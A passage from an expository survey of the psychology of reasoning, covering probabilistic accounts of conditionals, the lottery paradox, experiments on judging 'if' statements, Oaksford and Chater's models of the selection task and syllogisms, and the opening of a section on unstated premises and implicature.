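Modus tollens is p-valid too, but the paradoxes are not. In the investment example, "we will not invest" had a probability of 0.98, while the conditional probability of honest hands was only 0.1. Some inferences that look harmless also fail. You might be fairly confident that if it rained, it did not rain heavily, but the contrapositive, "if it rained heavily, it did not rain", has a probability of 0. Adams found that chaining conditionals is not safe either. In his example, if Brown wins the election, Smith will retire from politics, and if Smith dies before the election, Brown will win. It does not follow that if Smith dies before the election, Smith will retire.

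The conclusion of a p-valid argument can be much less probable than any of its premises. Suppose you believe each of ten premises to degree 0.95 and combine them with "and". Each has an uncertainty of 0.05, and these can total 0.5, so the conjunction's probability can be as low as 0.5. It is 0.5 if no two premises can be false together, because their chances of being false then add up. If the premises are independent, the conjunction has a probability of 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60.

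Confidence falls similarly along a chain of modus ponens inferences. Suppose you start from one fact and apply nine conditionals in turn, believing each of these ten premises to degree 0.95. By the Equation, each step multiplies the conclusion's minimum probability by 0.95, so the final conclusion has a probability of at least about 0.60, whether or not the premises are independent. With fourteen premises, this minimum drops below one half, and the argument no longer shows that the conclusion is likely, though it may be for other reasons. Someone who checks only that each step is valid, and treats every intermediate conclusion as established, will not notice this loss.

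The lottery paradox, which the philosopher Henry Kyburg published in 1961, is an extreme case of this. A fair lottery has 1,000 tickets and exactly one winner. Suppose you accept any statement with a probability above 0.99. Each ticket has a 0.999 probability of losing, so you accept of every ticket that it will lose. If you also accept whatever follows from what you accept, you must conclude that all the tickets will lose, even though you know that one will win.

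A thousand uncertainties of 0.001 add up to 1, so the high probabilities of the premises don't guarantee that their conjunction has a probability above 0, and in fact its probability is 0. This is a paradox only for people who want plain beliefs as well as degrees of belief. Most of us seem to want both, since we say "the shop is open" and plan around it without attaching a number. Kyburg's solution was to accept each premise without accepting their conjunction. The alternative is to deny that a high probability is enough for acceptance, which leaves the question of what else is required.

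### Asking people how probable a conditional is

Psychologists began to test the Equation directly in 2003. In *Conditionals and conditional probability*, Evans, Handley and Over (2003) told people how many cards of each kind were in a pack and asked how probable a conditional was. Wang et al. (2022) note that these conditionals were about one card drawn at random, not about all the cards. The answers ruled out the material conditional. Half of the participants used the conditional probability, and most of the rest used the probability of "p and q".

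Oberauer and Wilhelm (2003), in *The Meaning(s) of “If”*, designed an experiment that separates these possibilities well. They described 2,000 cards, each with a red or blue A or B, and asked about "if a card has an A, then it is red". They used four packs, for which the three readings predict different answers:

| Red A | Blue A | Cards with a B | Conditional probability | "A and red" | Material conditional |
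|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 100 | 1,000 | 90% | 45% | 95% |
| 900 | 900 | 200 | 50% | 45% | 55% |
| 90 | 10 | 1,900 | 90% | 4.5% | 99.5% |
| 100 | 100 | 1,800 | 50% | 5% | 95% |

They tested 61 high school students and then 2,255 people on the internet. In both groups, the estimates depended mainly on the proportion of A cards that were red. Of the internet participants, 52 per cent gave the conditional exactly the same probability that they gave to a card being red if it had an A on it. Another 10 per cent gave it the same probability as a card being a red A. Hardly anyone seemed to use the material conditional.

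The question asked how likely the statement was to be true of ten cards drawn at random. For the first pack, the chance of drawing ten cards with no blue A among them is about 60 per cent, so 90 was not the correct answer to the question as worded. People who answered 90 were probably thinking about a single card, or about how strongly an A indicates red, which makes the result good evidence of how people understand "if".

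In a third experiment, Oberauer and Wilhelm asked 2,198 people, without mentioning probability, whether "if there is an A on a card, then it is red" was true or false as a general rule about the cards. About 20 per cent called it true when 90 per cent of the A cards were red, and about 11 per cent when half of them were. This difference is in the direction the Equation suggests, but a high conditional probability was not enough to make most people call the general rule true.

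The answers that match "p and q" need explaining, since no sensible theory of "if" makes them correct. They fit the theory of mental models, in which people begin by imagining only the case where p and q are both true. Oberauer, Geiger and colleagues (2007), in *Two meanings of “if”?*, tested two other explanations and ruled them out. These answers become rarer with practice, and people who give them tend to score lower on tests of cognitive ability. They seem to depend on the unfamiliar packs of cards. When Over, Hadjichristidis and colleagues (2007), in *The probability of causal conditionals*, asked about causes and effects in the real world, P(q|p) was by far the best predictor of how probable people thought the conditional was.

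Most of this research was on Western participants. Nakamura, Shao and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Conditionals in the East*, repeated a French experiment with 175 Chinese and 197 Japanese students. They showed the students seven chips: three black squares, one white square, two black circles and one white circle. Some students judged the probability of "if the chip is square, then it is black" for a chip chosen at random. The table gives the percentage who chose each answer.

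| Answer | France | China | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3/4 (conditional probability) | 69 | 51 | 62 |
| 3/7 (the proportion of chips that are black squares) | 14 | 7 | 8 |
| 3/7 (classed as "holistic") | 0 | 15 | 16 |
| 6/7 (material conditional) | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Other | 15 | 27 | 11 |

The conditional probability was the most common answer in all three countries, and how often people gave it did not differ significantly between them. It did differ significantly when the question was about the chance of winning a bet on the conditional, with 61 per cent giving that answer in France, 37 in China and 36 in Japan. Nakamura and colleagues classed some answers as holistic based on the students' written calculations. Some students, for example, multiplied the proportion of chips that were square by the proportion of squares that were black. The researchers link this to a tendency among East Asians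 to consider a situation as a whole. That may be right, but the experiment did not measure anyone's style of thinking, and the holistic answer equals the probability of "square and black".

### Uncertain premises in the laboratory

The Equation is about single judgements, but two studies in 2015 examined whether people's beliefs in premises and conclusions are consistent with each other. Evans, Thompson and Over (2015), in *Uncertain deduction and conditional reasoning*, gave 46 Canadian students 48 conditionals about current affairs. One was that skin cancer would become less common if more people used sunscreen. Half of the students rated the probability of each statement separately. The other half saw the statements arranged as arguments, with the premises above the conclusion.

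Students who saw whole arguments satisfied p-validity 87 per cent of the time, compared with 82 per cent for those who saw separate statements. Random answers would often satisfy it too, because uncertain premises permit a wide range of answers. After subtracting the rate expected by chance, Evans and colleagues found margins of 9 percentage points for whole arguments and 2.5 for separate statements. For coherence, which is stricter, the raw figures were 62 and 51 per cent, and the margins over chance were 9 points and under 2 points.

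Students did well on modus ponens, but did no better than chance on modus tollens, and usually worse. One reason may be that they underrated negative statements. On average, they gave an event a probability of 0.52 and its negation 0.39, which is incoherent because the two should add up to 1. They also gave the conclusions of affirming the consequent as much confidence as p-validity would require, although that inference is not p-valid. So the old difficulties with modus tollens and the fallacies remain even when reasoning is judged by degrees of belief.

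Cruz, Baratgin and colleagues (2015), in *Bayesian reasoning with ifs and ands and ors*, used coherence to find out what people mean by "if". They asked 871 people online about inferences such as the step from "Linda votes Labour or Green" to "if Linda does not vote Labour, she votes Green". If "if" is the material conditional, the two statements are equivalent and should get the same probability. On the Equation, the conditional can be less probable but never more. Because the Equation's condition is easier to satisfy, Cruz and colleagues also looked only at people who gave the two statements different probabilities. These people rated the conditional lower more often than chance would predict. If they had been trying to give equal answers and making random errors, they should have rated it too high about as often as too low.

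In a smaller experiment with 48 French students, however, many rated "Linda is a feminist and a banker" as more probable than "Linda is a banker", even when inferring the second from the first. People can therefore respect the probabilities of conditionals and still violate one of the simplest rules of probability.

### Williamson's defence of the material conditional

The philosopher Timothy Williamson accepts that people use the Ramsey test, but argues in *Suppose and Tell* (2020) that "if" means the material conditional. On this view, supposing p and then judging q is a heuristic, a quick method that usually works and sometimes misleads. Lewis's proof then supports his view, because it shows that there is no proposition whose probability the method always gets right.

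There is also an old argument that "if" must be the material conditional. A detective who knows that the butler or the cook stole the jewel can conclude that if the butler didn't, the cook did. If this step is always valid, "not-p or q" implies "if p then q". Modus ponens gives the reverse implication, so the two must be equivalent.

Cruz and colleagues answer with the example of a stolen bicycle. If you are confident that your bicycle is outside your flat in Paris, you should be at least as confident that it is there or in Timbuktu. But you don't believe that if it is not outside your flat, it is in Timbuktu, because all your confidence in the "or" sentence comes from its first half. The detective's inference is reasonable because the evidence would still point to the cook if the butler turned out to be innocent.

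Williamson can reply that the Timbuktu conditional is probable and that the heuristic makes us reject it. Experiments on how people judge conditionals cannot refute this, because his account predicts the same judgements as the Equation. His account also doesn't lead to bad investments, since an investor can still use conditional probabilities to decide. But the dispute is now about what "if" means, and both sides agree that people evaluate a conditional by supposing its first part.

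### Whether "if" needs a connection between its parts

Edgington noticed a problem for the Equation in sentences such as "if Napoleon is dead, Oxford is in England". The conditional probability is practically 1, since Oxford is in England whatever happened to Napoleon. Yet many people would reject the sentence. In 2016 Niels Skovgaard-Olsen, Henrik Singmann and Karl Christoph Klauer confirmed in an experiment that people rated a conditional as less probable than q given p when p had nothing to do with q.

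The philosopher Igor Douven and others conclude that the meaning of "if p then q" includes a connection between p and q. In their view, known as inferentialism, the conditional is true only if q follows from p by a sufficiently strong argument, which need not be deductive. In 2022 Douven, Shira Elqayam and Patricia Mirabile reported that the strength of this argument is a better predictor than P(q|p) of how probable people find a conditional.

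Over and Evans object that useful conditionals often deny a connection. A doctor may tell parents that if their children are vaccinated, they will not get autism, to make the point that vaccination makes no difference. "If Mark presses the power button on his TV, the screen will remain blank" is also acceptable. They think the 2016 experiment should have compared natural sentences with ones like the blank-screen example, rather than with bizarre ones such as "if Mark is wearing socks, his TV will be working". Inferentialists can call conditionals that deny a connection non-standard, but they then need a way to identify them that doesn't rely on their failure to fit the theory.

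Bourlier, Jacquet and colleagues (2023), in *Coherence, not conditional meaning, accounts for the relevance effect*, suggest that the Napoleon sentence is odd because listeners expect neighbouring statements to be related, not because of what "if" means. "Napoleon is dead. Oxford is in England" is odd too. Linguists call this kind of relatedness discourse coherence, which is different from the coherence of probabilities. In the experiment, 50 French speakers read eight pairs of statements, each presented with "if", with "and", and as two separate sentences. For each version, they chose whether "as a result", "despite this" or neither best expressed the link. If the meaning of "if" includes a connection, people should choose "as a result" more often for conditionals than for the other forms.

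At first the form seemed to matter. Bourlier and colleagues then left out the pairs in which the second statement explains the first, such as a broken vase and someone dropping it, because "and" does not normally express that relation. In the remaining pairs, the form made no clear difference. But the restriction on "and" does not fully explain the pattern in the pairs they removed. For those pairs, people chose "as a result" 79 per cent of the time with "if" and only 57 per cent with two separate sentences, which do not use "and". Inferentialists would expect this kind of difference. The participants also only chose between interpretations, whereas the 2016 experiment measured how probable people found each conditional.

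## Logic puzzles reanalysed as problems of probability, 1994 to today

If people judge "if p then q" by the probability of q given p, the psychologists of the 1960s may have marked their participants by the wrong standard. Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater reanalysed three of the old puzzles (the conditional inferences, the four cards and the syllogisms). For each, they worked out the sensible answer for someone who treats the statements as uncertain. These answers were much like the ones earlier researchers had counted as errors.

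### Rational analysis

Oaksford and Chater took their method, rational analysis, from the American psychologist John Anderson, who had used it to study memory and categorisation. The researcher states what goal people have and what their environment is like, assumes as little as possible about the limits of their minds, and derives the best behaviour under those conditions. The researcher then compares that behaviour with what people do and revises the analysis if necessary. Chater and Oaksford, in *Ten years of the rational analysis of cognition*, compare the method to explaining the heart by saying that it pumps blood, which tells us what the heart is for but not how its muscle contracts.

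Researchers who offer a rational analysis are not claiming that people multiply probabilities in their heads. Oaksford and Chater also don't think it matters much that people do badly at written probability problems. In *Précis of Bayesian Rationality*, they point out that the retina may perform elaborate mathematical operations on an image, but this doesn't help anyone do the same operations in a maths problem.

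A probabilistic model's predictions depend heavily on its description of the environment. The rules of probability are the same for swans and for drinks machines, and they predict nothing about a particular puzzle about swans until we say how common swans are, or how common people take them to be. We should therefore ask where each model's numbers come from, and whether anything supports them apart from the answers they are meant to explain.

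### Four inferences from three numbers

In *Probabilities and Polarity Biases in Conditional Inference*, Oaksford, Chater and Larkin (2000) assumed that people accept a conditional inference to the extent that its conclusion is probable given the second premise. P(q|p), P(p) and P(q) then determine the predicted acceptance of all four inferences.

Take the conditional "if it is sunny in Wimbledon, John plays tennis". Suppose half of all days are sunny, and John plays on 90 per cent of sunny days and 60 per cent of all days. Out of 100 days, 45 are sunny with tennis, 5 are sunny without, 15 are dull with tennis, and 35 are dull without.

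| Inference | Formula | In the example | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modus ponens | P(q\|p) | 45 of 50 sunny days have tennis | 0.90 |
| Modus tollens | [1 − P(q) − P(p)(1 − P(q\|p))] / [1 − P(q)] | 35 of 40 days without tennis are dull | 0.875 |
| Affirming the consequent | P(p) × P(q\|p) / P(q) | 45 of 60 days with tennis are sunny | 0.75 |
| Denying the antecedent | [1 − P(q) − P(p)(1 − P(q\|p))] / [1 − P(p)] | 35 of 50 dull days have no tennis | 0.70 |

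This is the order in which people usually accept the four inferences. Predicting it with the model does not require the assumption that people misread "if" or lose track of a possibility. Modus ponens differs from the other three inferences because the conditional premise gives P(q|p) directly. The other three also depend on people's own estimates of how often the sun shines and how often John plays.

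The sizes of the differences are wrong, though. Nearly everyone accepts modus ponens and only about 60 per cent accept modus tollens, while the example puts them 2.5 points apart. Choosing other numbers does not help much. The formulas allow 0.95 for modus ponens and 0.60 for modus tollens, but if affirming the consequent is to be no higher than modus tollens, denying the antecedent has to be about 0.11 or lower. In Ruth Byrne's library experiment, the group with one conditional denied the antecedent 46 per cent of the time. When Oaksford and Chater chose the three numbers that best fitted a large collection of experiments, the model made the gap between the two valid inferences too small and the gap between the two fallacies too large.

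Their repair concerns what people learn from being told the second premise. Consider "if I turn the key, the car starts", followed by "the car did not start". People would normally mention this only if someone had tried to start the car, so the remark suggests that the key was turned and the car still did not start. This lowers belief in the conditional, whereas conditionalization requires that belief to stay the same, a condition called invariance. Seeing a silent car parked in a driveway does not suggest a failed attempt to start it, so we readily conclude that nobody has turned the key.

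In the tennis example, suppose we lower P(q|p) from 0.9 to 0.7 for every inference except modus ponens and leave the other two numbers alone. Modus tollens drops to 0.63, affirming the consequent to 0.58 and denying the antecedent to 0.50, while modus ponens stays at 0.90. These values are close to how often people accept each inference. The explanation for the adjustment is convincing for modus tollens but less so for the two fallacies, where Oaksford and Chater have to say that a car starting without the key also makes us doubt that turning the key starts it. The adjustment also adds a fourth adjustable number when there are only four acceptance rates to fit, and critics have objected to this kind of flexibility.

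The model does better with an old puzzle about negation. In 1972, Jonathan Evans introduced a method that uses conditionals containing negations, such as "if a bird is a swan, then it is not red". People accept more inferences when the conclusion is negative. Across seven studies, Oaksford and colleagues found that people denied the antecedent 60 per cent of the time when this gave a negative conclusion and 39 per cent when it gave a positive one. For modus tollens, the figures were 71 and 38 per cent.

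Most birds are not red, so "it is not red" is usually a safe conclusion. A preference for conclusions containing "not" can therefore make sense in terms of probability, though it looks like a bias by the standards of logic, which give no reason for it. Suppose P(p) is 0.2 and P(q|p) is 0.9. The formula for denying the antecedent gives the conclusion not-q a probability of 0.85 if P(q) is 0.3, but only 0.35 if P(q) is 0.7. Oaksford and colleagues tested this explanation by removing the negations and varying the probabilities. In two of their three experiments, they told people how many of the cards from a faulty printing machine had each shape and colour. In the third, they used everyday rules whose probabilities they had measured beforehand. People preferred the conclusions that were probable to begin with.

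One result fits the probabilistic account less well. Evans and Simon Handley reported in 1999 that the preference for negative conclusions seemed to disappear when the second premise used another letter, such as K, instead of "not A". This change in wording doesn't affect how probable the conclusion is, so on that account the preference should have remained.

Another difficulty is that people seem to respond to the conditional premise itself. If someone already knows how often John plays when it is sunny, then adding "if it is sunny, John plays" to "it is sunny" should make no difference. But people give the conclusion a higher probability when the conditional is stated. Singmann, Klauer and Over (2014), in *New normative standards of conditional reasoning and the dual-source model*, explain this with a model in which people combine what they know about the subject with how good they think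 the form of the argument is. Suppose someone's knowledge gives the conclusion a probability of 0.7, and they are 0.9 sure that modus ponens is a good form. When they are unsure of the form they fall back on their knowledge, so the estimate from form is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.7, or 0.97. Weighting the two estimates equally gives about 0.84.

Singmann and colleagues tested 30 people on everyday conditionals such as "if Greece leaves the euro then Italy will too", and measured sensitivity to logical form in a separate task with abstract materials. Their model predicted the everyday answers as well as a model fitted only to those answers. Oaksford and Chater could reply that hearing someone assert a conditional is evidence for it, and so raises P(q|p). That seems right, but they would still need to explain the size of the increase.

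### What a card is worth

Oaksford and Chater's best-known reanalysis is of Peter Wason's four-card task, in which the logically correct choice is p and not-q but most people choose p and q, or p alone. *A Rational Analysis of the Selection Task as Optimal Data Selection* (1994) treats each card as an experiment a scientist might run. A good experiment is one from which we expect to learn a lot about which of two hypotheses is true. Here the hypotheses are that p makes q likely and that p and q are unrelated.

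Claude Shannon's information theory supplies a measure of uncertainty. If one hypothesis has probability h and the other 1 − h, the uncertainty in bits is

−h × log₂(h) − (1 − h) × log₂(1 − h)

This is 1 bit when the two are equally likely, 0.81 bits when their probabilities are 0.75 and 0.25, and 0 bits when we are certain.

Suppose that each card describes a bird, with its species on one side and its colour on the other, and that the rule is "if it is a swan, it is white". One bird in five is a swan (P(p) = 0.2) and three in ten are white (P(q) = 0.3). If the rule holds, 90 per cent of swans are white. If species and colour are unrelated, 30 per cent are, like birds in general. We start out thinking that each hypothesis is equally likely. To work out what the swan card is worth:

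1. The chance of finding white on the back is 0.9 under one hypothesis and 0.3 under the other, which averages 0.6.
2. If we find white, Bayes' theorem raises the rule to 0.75, and the uncertainty is 0.81 bits.
3. If we find another colour, which has a chance of 0.4, the rule falls to 0.125, and the uncertainty is 0.54 bits.
4. The expected uncertainty is 0.6 × 0.81 + 0.4 × 0.54, or 0.70 bits. We started with 1 bit, so we expect to gain 0.30.

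The same steps give the values for the other cards. Oaksford and Chater compiled the data in the last column from earlier studies, which tested 845 participants in total on 34 versions of the abstract task.

| Visible side | What could be on the back | Chance if the rule holds | Chance if unrelated | Expected gain (bits) | People who chose this kind of card (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swan (p) | white | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 89 |
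| White (q) | swan | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 62 |
| Not white (not-q) | swan | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 25 |
| Not a swan (not-p) | white | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 16 |

The calculation ranks the cards in the order of their popularity. Finding a swan on the back of the not-white card would be very informative, since it would lower the probability of the rule from 0.50 to 0.125. But the chance of that is only about 0.11, and any other result raises the probability only to 0.55. *Précis of Bayesian Rationality* makes the same point with the hypothesis that people bitten by vampire bats grow pointed teeth. If we meet someone with pointed teeth, it is worth asking whether a bat has bitten them. Interviewing people with ordinary teeth would be a waste of time, although any one of them could in principle refute the hypothesis.

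The 1994 version allowed no exceptions to the rule and gave the not-p card a value of exactly zero. Oaksford and Chater revised it in *Optimal data selection* (2003) to allow exceptions.

### The rarity assumption

The result depends on p and q both being fairly uncommon, which Oaksford and Chater call the rarity assumption. If 70 per cent of birds are white instead of 30, and everything else stays the same, the swan card is worth 0.05 bits, the not-white card 0.03, and the white card only 0.003. We learn little from finding that a white bird is a swan when most birds are white anyway. The best cards are now p and not-q, which are also the correct choices in logic.

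Oaksford and Chater defend the assumption of rarity by arguing that most words pick out a minority of things. Most birds are not swans, most people do not have a given disease, and causal hypotheses usually link one uncommon thing to another. Craig McKenzie and colleagues have since found independent support for this.

The assumption of rarity is harder to defend for the cards that Wason actually used. About one letter in five is a vowel, but half of all numbers are even. With these probabilities, the model values the 7 at 0.05 bits and the 4 at only 0.02, so someone who took the cards at face value should prefer the 7, which is also the logically correct choice. For the model to explain the usual choice, people must carry over an expectation from ordinary life that these cards do not satisfy. Oaksford and Chater accept this, and say that it is reasonable for people to rely on their long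 experience of conditionals about uncommon things because they have no experience of this puzzle. That is plausible, but it weakens the claim of rationality, because it means that the usual choice is a mistake on the task as given, even though it suits the world outside the laboratory.

### Tests of the card model

If people are sensitive to how common p and q are, changing the probabilities should change which cards they choose. The psychologist Kris Kirby varied the probabilities in experiments published in 1994. A computer had printed cards with a number from 0 to 1,000 on one side and a plus or minus on the other, and participants checked whether it had made a mistake. For some, the rule was about cards with a 0, and for others, cards with any number from 1 to 1,000, so P(p) was either tiny or almost 1.

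| Card | Chosen when p is rare (%) | Chosen when p is common (%) |
|---|---|---|
| p | 78 | 55 |
| q | 60 | 41 |
| not-q | 49 | 73 |
| not-p | 29 | 48 |

Kirby expected the rise for not-q, because a card with the wrong sign is more likely to have a p behind it when p is common. The other three changes surprised him, but Oaksford and Chater showed that their model predicts them. They did adjust one input slightly in the model's favour. Kirby had told participants in his second experiment that the computer made errors 10 per cent of the time, but Oaksford and Chater used 1 per cent in the model, on the grounds that nobody would believe a computer made so many errors. The fall for q was also not reliable across Kirby's experiments.

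In 1997, Oaksford and colleagues used a version of the selection task with only q and not-q cards, where participants could ask for up to 15 of each, one after another. When q was common, people asked for more not-q cards and fewer q cards, as the model predicts. The same effect may explain an older result. In 1970, Johnson-Laird and Wason told people that one box held 15 black shapes and another held 15 white ones, and asked them to test "all the triangles are black". Everyone eventually asked for all 15 white shapes, and nobody asked for more than nine black ones. Half the shapes were black, so q was not rare. But the participants saw the result of each choice before making the next, so they may simply have learned which shapes were useful.

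In 1969, Wason tried to talk participants into the logical answer by leading them step by step to agree that a p card with not-q on the back would refute the rule. Many then chose the not-q card but added the q card as well. The model helps to explain this, because anyone who finds q more informative than not-q, and is persuaded that not-q is worth turning over, should think the same of q. By the end, only 42 per cent chose p and not-q alone, which is hard to reconcile with the story of the psychologist whose participants always accepted the logical solution once they heard it.

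A rival explanation, called matching bias, is that people choose whichever cards are mentioned in the rule. Given "if there is an A on one side, there is not a 2 on the other", most people choose A and 2, which is the logically correct answer. But "not a 2" is true of many numbers, and when the second part of a rule is commonly true, the information model also predicts A and 2. In 2001 Hiroshi Yama tested the two explanations against each other with a rule about people who are not Rhesus positive. He told participants that Rhesus negative blood is rare, so "not Rhesus positive" described a rare group. Matching bias predicts that people will choose the positive card, because it is mentioned in the rule, while information gain predicts the negative card. The choices were largely in line with information gain.

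Jonathan Nelson (2005) compared several measures of how useful a piece of evidence is, using a related task and cases where the measures give different results. People's choices had a correlation of 0.78 with expected information gain and −0.22 with another popular measure, which is based on how many times more likely the evidence is under one hypothesis than under the other.

Evans and David Over objected in 1996 that information gain was the wrong norm. Oddly, a card that moved our belief in the rule from 0.25 to 0.75 would count as uninformative by this measure, because the uncertainty would stay at 0.81 bits. Oaksford and Chater (1996), in *Rational explanation of the selection task*, answered that an equivalent measure avoids the problem. It measures how far the new beliefs are from the old ones, and when averaged over what might be on the back, it gives each card the same value as information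 gain does.

Some researchers found effects of probability, but Klaus Oberauer and colleagues varied it in 1999 and found none. Oaksford and Chater replied that the participants had not taken in the probabilities. Oaksford and Moyra Wakefield then showed people the cards one by one, so that they experienced how common each kind was, and the same materials produced the effect. This is a fair answer to the failed experiments, but it suggests that people use probabilities they have experienced more readily than ones they have been told.

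Khemlani (2018), in *50 years of the selection task*, describes a meta-analysis by Marco Ragni, Ilir Kola and Philip Johnson-Laird of 228 experiments. It favours a different theory, in which people's intuitions rest on a mental model of the rule and lead them to the cards that fit it, such as E and 4, while people who deliberate look for a counterexample. The three concluded that their results eliminated 14 of 15 later theories, including optimal data selection. According to *Ragni and Johnson-Laird ask* (2020), which prints summaries from both sides, critics thought that some of the chosen tests could not separate the theories. They also showed that the winning model often fails to fit the data, and that different settings of it make the same predictions, so no data could show which setting is right.

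The meta-analysis does not show which theory is right, because several can explain why people pick E and 4 in the standard version. The experiments by Kirby, Yama and Oaksford's group are better evidence for the information model, because they varied how common the items in the rule were and people's choices changed too.

### Rules to enforce

People do much better at the card task when somebody has to enforce the rule. In an experiment by Patricia Cheng and Keith Holyoak (1985), participants imagined being immigration officials checking that any passenger entering the country had been inoculated against cholera. Most chose the passenger who was entering and the one without the inoculation (p and not-q). Cheng and Holyoak thought that people learn rules of inference for situations involving permission. Leda Cosmides argued in 1989 that evolution has equipped us to detect cheats. In her version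 of the task, a tribal elder enforces the rule that a man who eats cassava root, a rare aphrodisiac reserved for the married, must have a tattoo on his face.

Cosmides also tested reversed rules. The cholera rule, reversed, would be "if a passenger has been inoculated, the passenger may enter". An official still needs to check people who are entering and people who lack the inoculation, but these are now q and not-p. Participants given a reversed rule chose those cards, which is wrong by the logical form of the conditional but right for catching people who break the rule. Ken Manktelow and Over found in 1991 that the choice also depends on the participant's role. A passenger worries about being inoculated and still turned away, and participants who took that kind of role chose the cards that could reveal this.

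For Oaksford and Chater, these are different problems from the one Wason set. The cholera rule remains in force however many people break it, so it is not a hypothesis to gain information about. Oaksford and Chater therefore replaced expected information with expected utility, the average benefit of turning a card over, weighted by the chances of what might be on the back. They gave turning any card a cost of 0.1 and finding a violator a benefit of 5. If there is a 0.2 chance that an uninoculated passenger is entering, turning that passenger's card is worth 0.2 × 4.9 − 0.8 × 0.1, or 0.9. Turning a card that cannot reveal a violator is worth −0.1. With these values, checking is worthwhile for anyone whose chance of being a violator is above 2 per cent.

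The best evidence for this account comes from another of Kirby's experiments, on the rule that people who drink beer must be over 21. Participants could check people aged 19, 12 and 4. Some read that they might be fired for bothering an innocent customer, and others read that they might be fired for missing a guilty one.

| Warning | Checked the 19-year-old (%) | Checked the 12-year-old (%) | Checked the 4-year-old (%) |
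|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86 | 76 | 71 |
| About bothering the innocent | 81 | 47 | 39 |
| About missing the guilty | 97 | 86 | 80 |

All three customers are equally under age, so a rule that says "check the under-age" treats them alike. People's choices varied with how likely the customer was to be drinking and with the price of a mistake. (Seven in ten would still ask a four-year-old what was in the glass.)

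Oaksford and Chater's theory allows for people having special knowledge about permissions or cheats, since they could use it to judge which outcomes matter. But its predictions sometimes differ from those of the evolutionary account. Nick Perham and Oaksford (2005) used the rule "if you clean up blood, then you must wear gloves" in a story where the main aim was to catch people who wore gloves without needing them. Participants were less likely to check people who were cleaning up, or who had no gloves, than when the rule was about packaging. Perham and Oaksford explained this by the regret people expect to feel at coming across blood. They say the evolutionary account predicts, if anything, more checking when there is a threat.

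Cosmides also asked some participants to find out whether a social rule was in force, instead of looking for people who broke it. Although the content was similar, they chose cards much as people do with letters and numbers. This supports Oaksford and Chater's view that people's choices depend on what they think the task is. It also means that success on social rules is only weak evidence about whether people reason by logic or by probability, because someone looking for violators will pick the same cards on either account.

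### Syllogisms

The third model concerns arguments with "all", "some" and "no", which seem especially suited to logic. Chater and Oaksford (1999), in *The Probability Heuristics Model of Syllogistic Reasoning*, translated these words into conditional probabilities. "All swans are white" means that the probability of something being white, given that it is a swan, is 1. The probability is 0 for "no", above 0 for "some", and below 1 for "some are not". "Most" and "few" fit in easily, as probabilities a little below 1 and a little above 0.

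They then ranked the statements by how surprising each would be for two categories picked at random. This again uses the rarity assumption. Most categories do not overlap, so "no toupees are tables" is unsurprising, while "all toupees are tables" would be very surprising. From most to least informative, the order is "all", "most", "few", "some", "no" and, far behind, "some are not".

Unlike the other two models, this one also describes what people do step by step. Take two premises:

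- All beekeepers are artists.
- Some chemists are beekeepers.

1. Give the conclusion the same form as the less informative premise. That is the one with "some".
2. If that premise begins with a term that the conclusion needs, begin the conclusion with it too. This gives "some chemists are artists".
3. Be as confident as the *more* informative premise is informative. That premise begins with "all", so be very confident.

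People may also offer a second choice, "some chemists are not artists", because when "some are" is true, "some are not" usually is as well. But they tend to avoid conclusions of that form, which contain so little information.

In this case the conclusion is valid. If we change the first premise to "all artists are beekeepers", the three steps give the same conclusion with the same confidence, but it no longer follows, since the chemists who keep bees might not be artists. The model therefore explains both why people do quite well on valid syllogisms and why they draw conclusions from invalid ones. The steps also approximate the probabilities well. In *Précis of Bayesian Rationality*, Oaksford and Chater count 69 pairs of premises, including ones with "most" and "few", from which some conclusion follows on their probabilistic reading. The first step picks the right form for 54 of them.

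Chater and Oaksford compared the model with five earlier experiments. There are 64 pairs of traditional premises and five possible responses to each, including "nothing follows", so the model had to predict 320 percentages. With six adjustable numbers, its predictions correlated at 0.90 with the data. Lance Rips's mental logic did about equally well on Rips's own experiment (0.82 against 0.81), but used nine adjustable numbers to the heuristics' five.

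The heuristics do not account for everything. When the more informative premise began with "all", people gave the model's preferred answer 79 per cent of the time if it was valid and 60 per cent if it was not, so they have some sense of validity that the three steps do not capture. From "some X are Y" and "no Z are Y", the first step produces a conclusion with "no", but the most common answer to such problems is the valid one, which has the form "some are not". A theory from 1935, which holds that people go by the "atmosphere" of the premises, predicts this answer and makes nearly the same predictions as the heuristics elsewhere. Chater and Oaksford think that it succeeded because it approximates their own theory.

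Mental models theory predicts that a syllogism is harder when people must imagine more possibilities. It ranks the difficulty of the valid syllogisms in nearly the same order as the probability heuristics do. But when Stephen Newstead and colleagues asked people in 1999 to write down or draw the possibilities they had considered, the number they produced was unrelated to the number the theory requires. In 2012, Khemlani and Johnson-Laird compared 12 theories of the syllogism, including the probability heuristics and the mental models theory they themselves supported, and judged none of them adequate.

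The heuristics were the first of these theories to make predictions about "most" and "few". When participants were told that all beekeepers are artists and most chemists are beekeepers, 85 per cent concluded that most chemists are artists. When the first premise was instead "most beekeepers are artists", 65 per cent still drew that conclusion. With these premises, the conclusion is reasonable if being a chemist makes no difference to whether a beekeeper is an artist, but it is false if the beekeepers who are chemists are the ones who are not artists.

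## Unstated premises, implied meaning and fallacies that can be good arguments, 1975 to today

The experimenters who used cards and syllogisms wrote out every premise and meant each sentence literally. People in conversation leave premises out and mean more than they say, so their words alone do not determine which argument they are making. A listener who sensibly infers what was left unsaid can look illogical to anyone who checks only the words.

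### Missing premises

"Tweety is a bird, so Tweety flies" has the invalid form "p, so q". Philosophers call an argument with an unstated premise an enthymeme, and the speaker's words here are consistent with three different premises. If the missing premise is "all birds fly", the argument is valid but the premise is false. If it is "birds normally fly" or "a bird very probably flies", the premise is true but the conclusion doesn't follow with certainty.

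Oaksford quotes the philosopher Daniel Dennett's remark that most people "never engage in explicit non-enthymematic formal reasoning", that is, formal reasoning with every premise stated. Oaksford thinks laboratory tasks that demand it are a poor place to start a general theory of reasoning. When an argument leaves a premise unstated, logic doesn't determine which one to add, because adding "if p then q" makes any argument from p to q valid, including "the moon is round, so ghosts exist".

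### Implied meaning

In 1975 the philosopher Paul Grice described how speakers convey more than the literal meaning of their words, and called the extra meaning an implicature. Skoczeń and Smywiński-Pohl (2021), in *Numeral terms and the predictive potential of Bayesian updating*, give the example of someone who is asked before noon whether they are hungry and replies that they have had breakfast. We take this to mean that they are not hungry, but they could add "but I am still hungry" without contradicting themselves, so the implicature does not follow logically from the reply.

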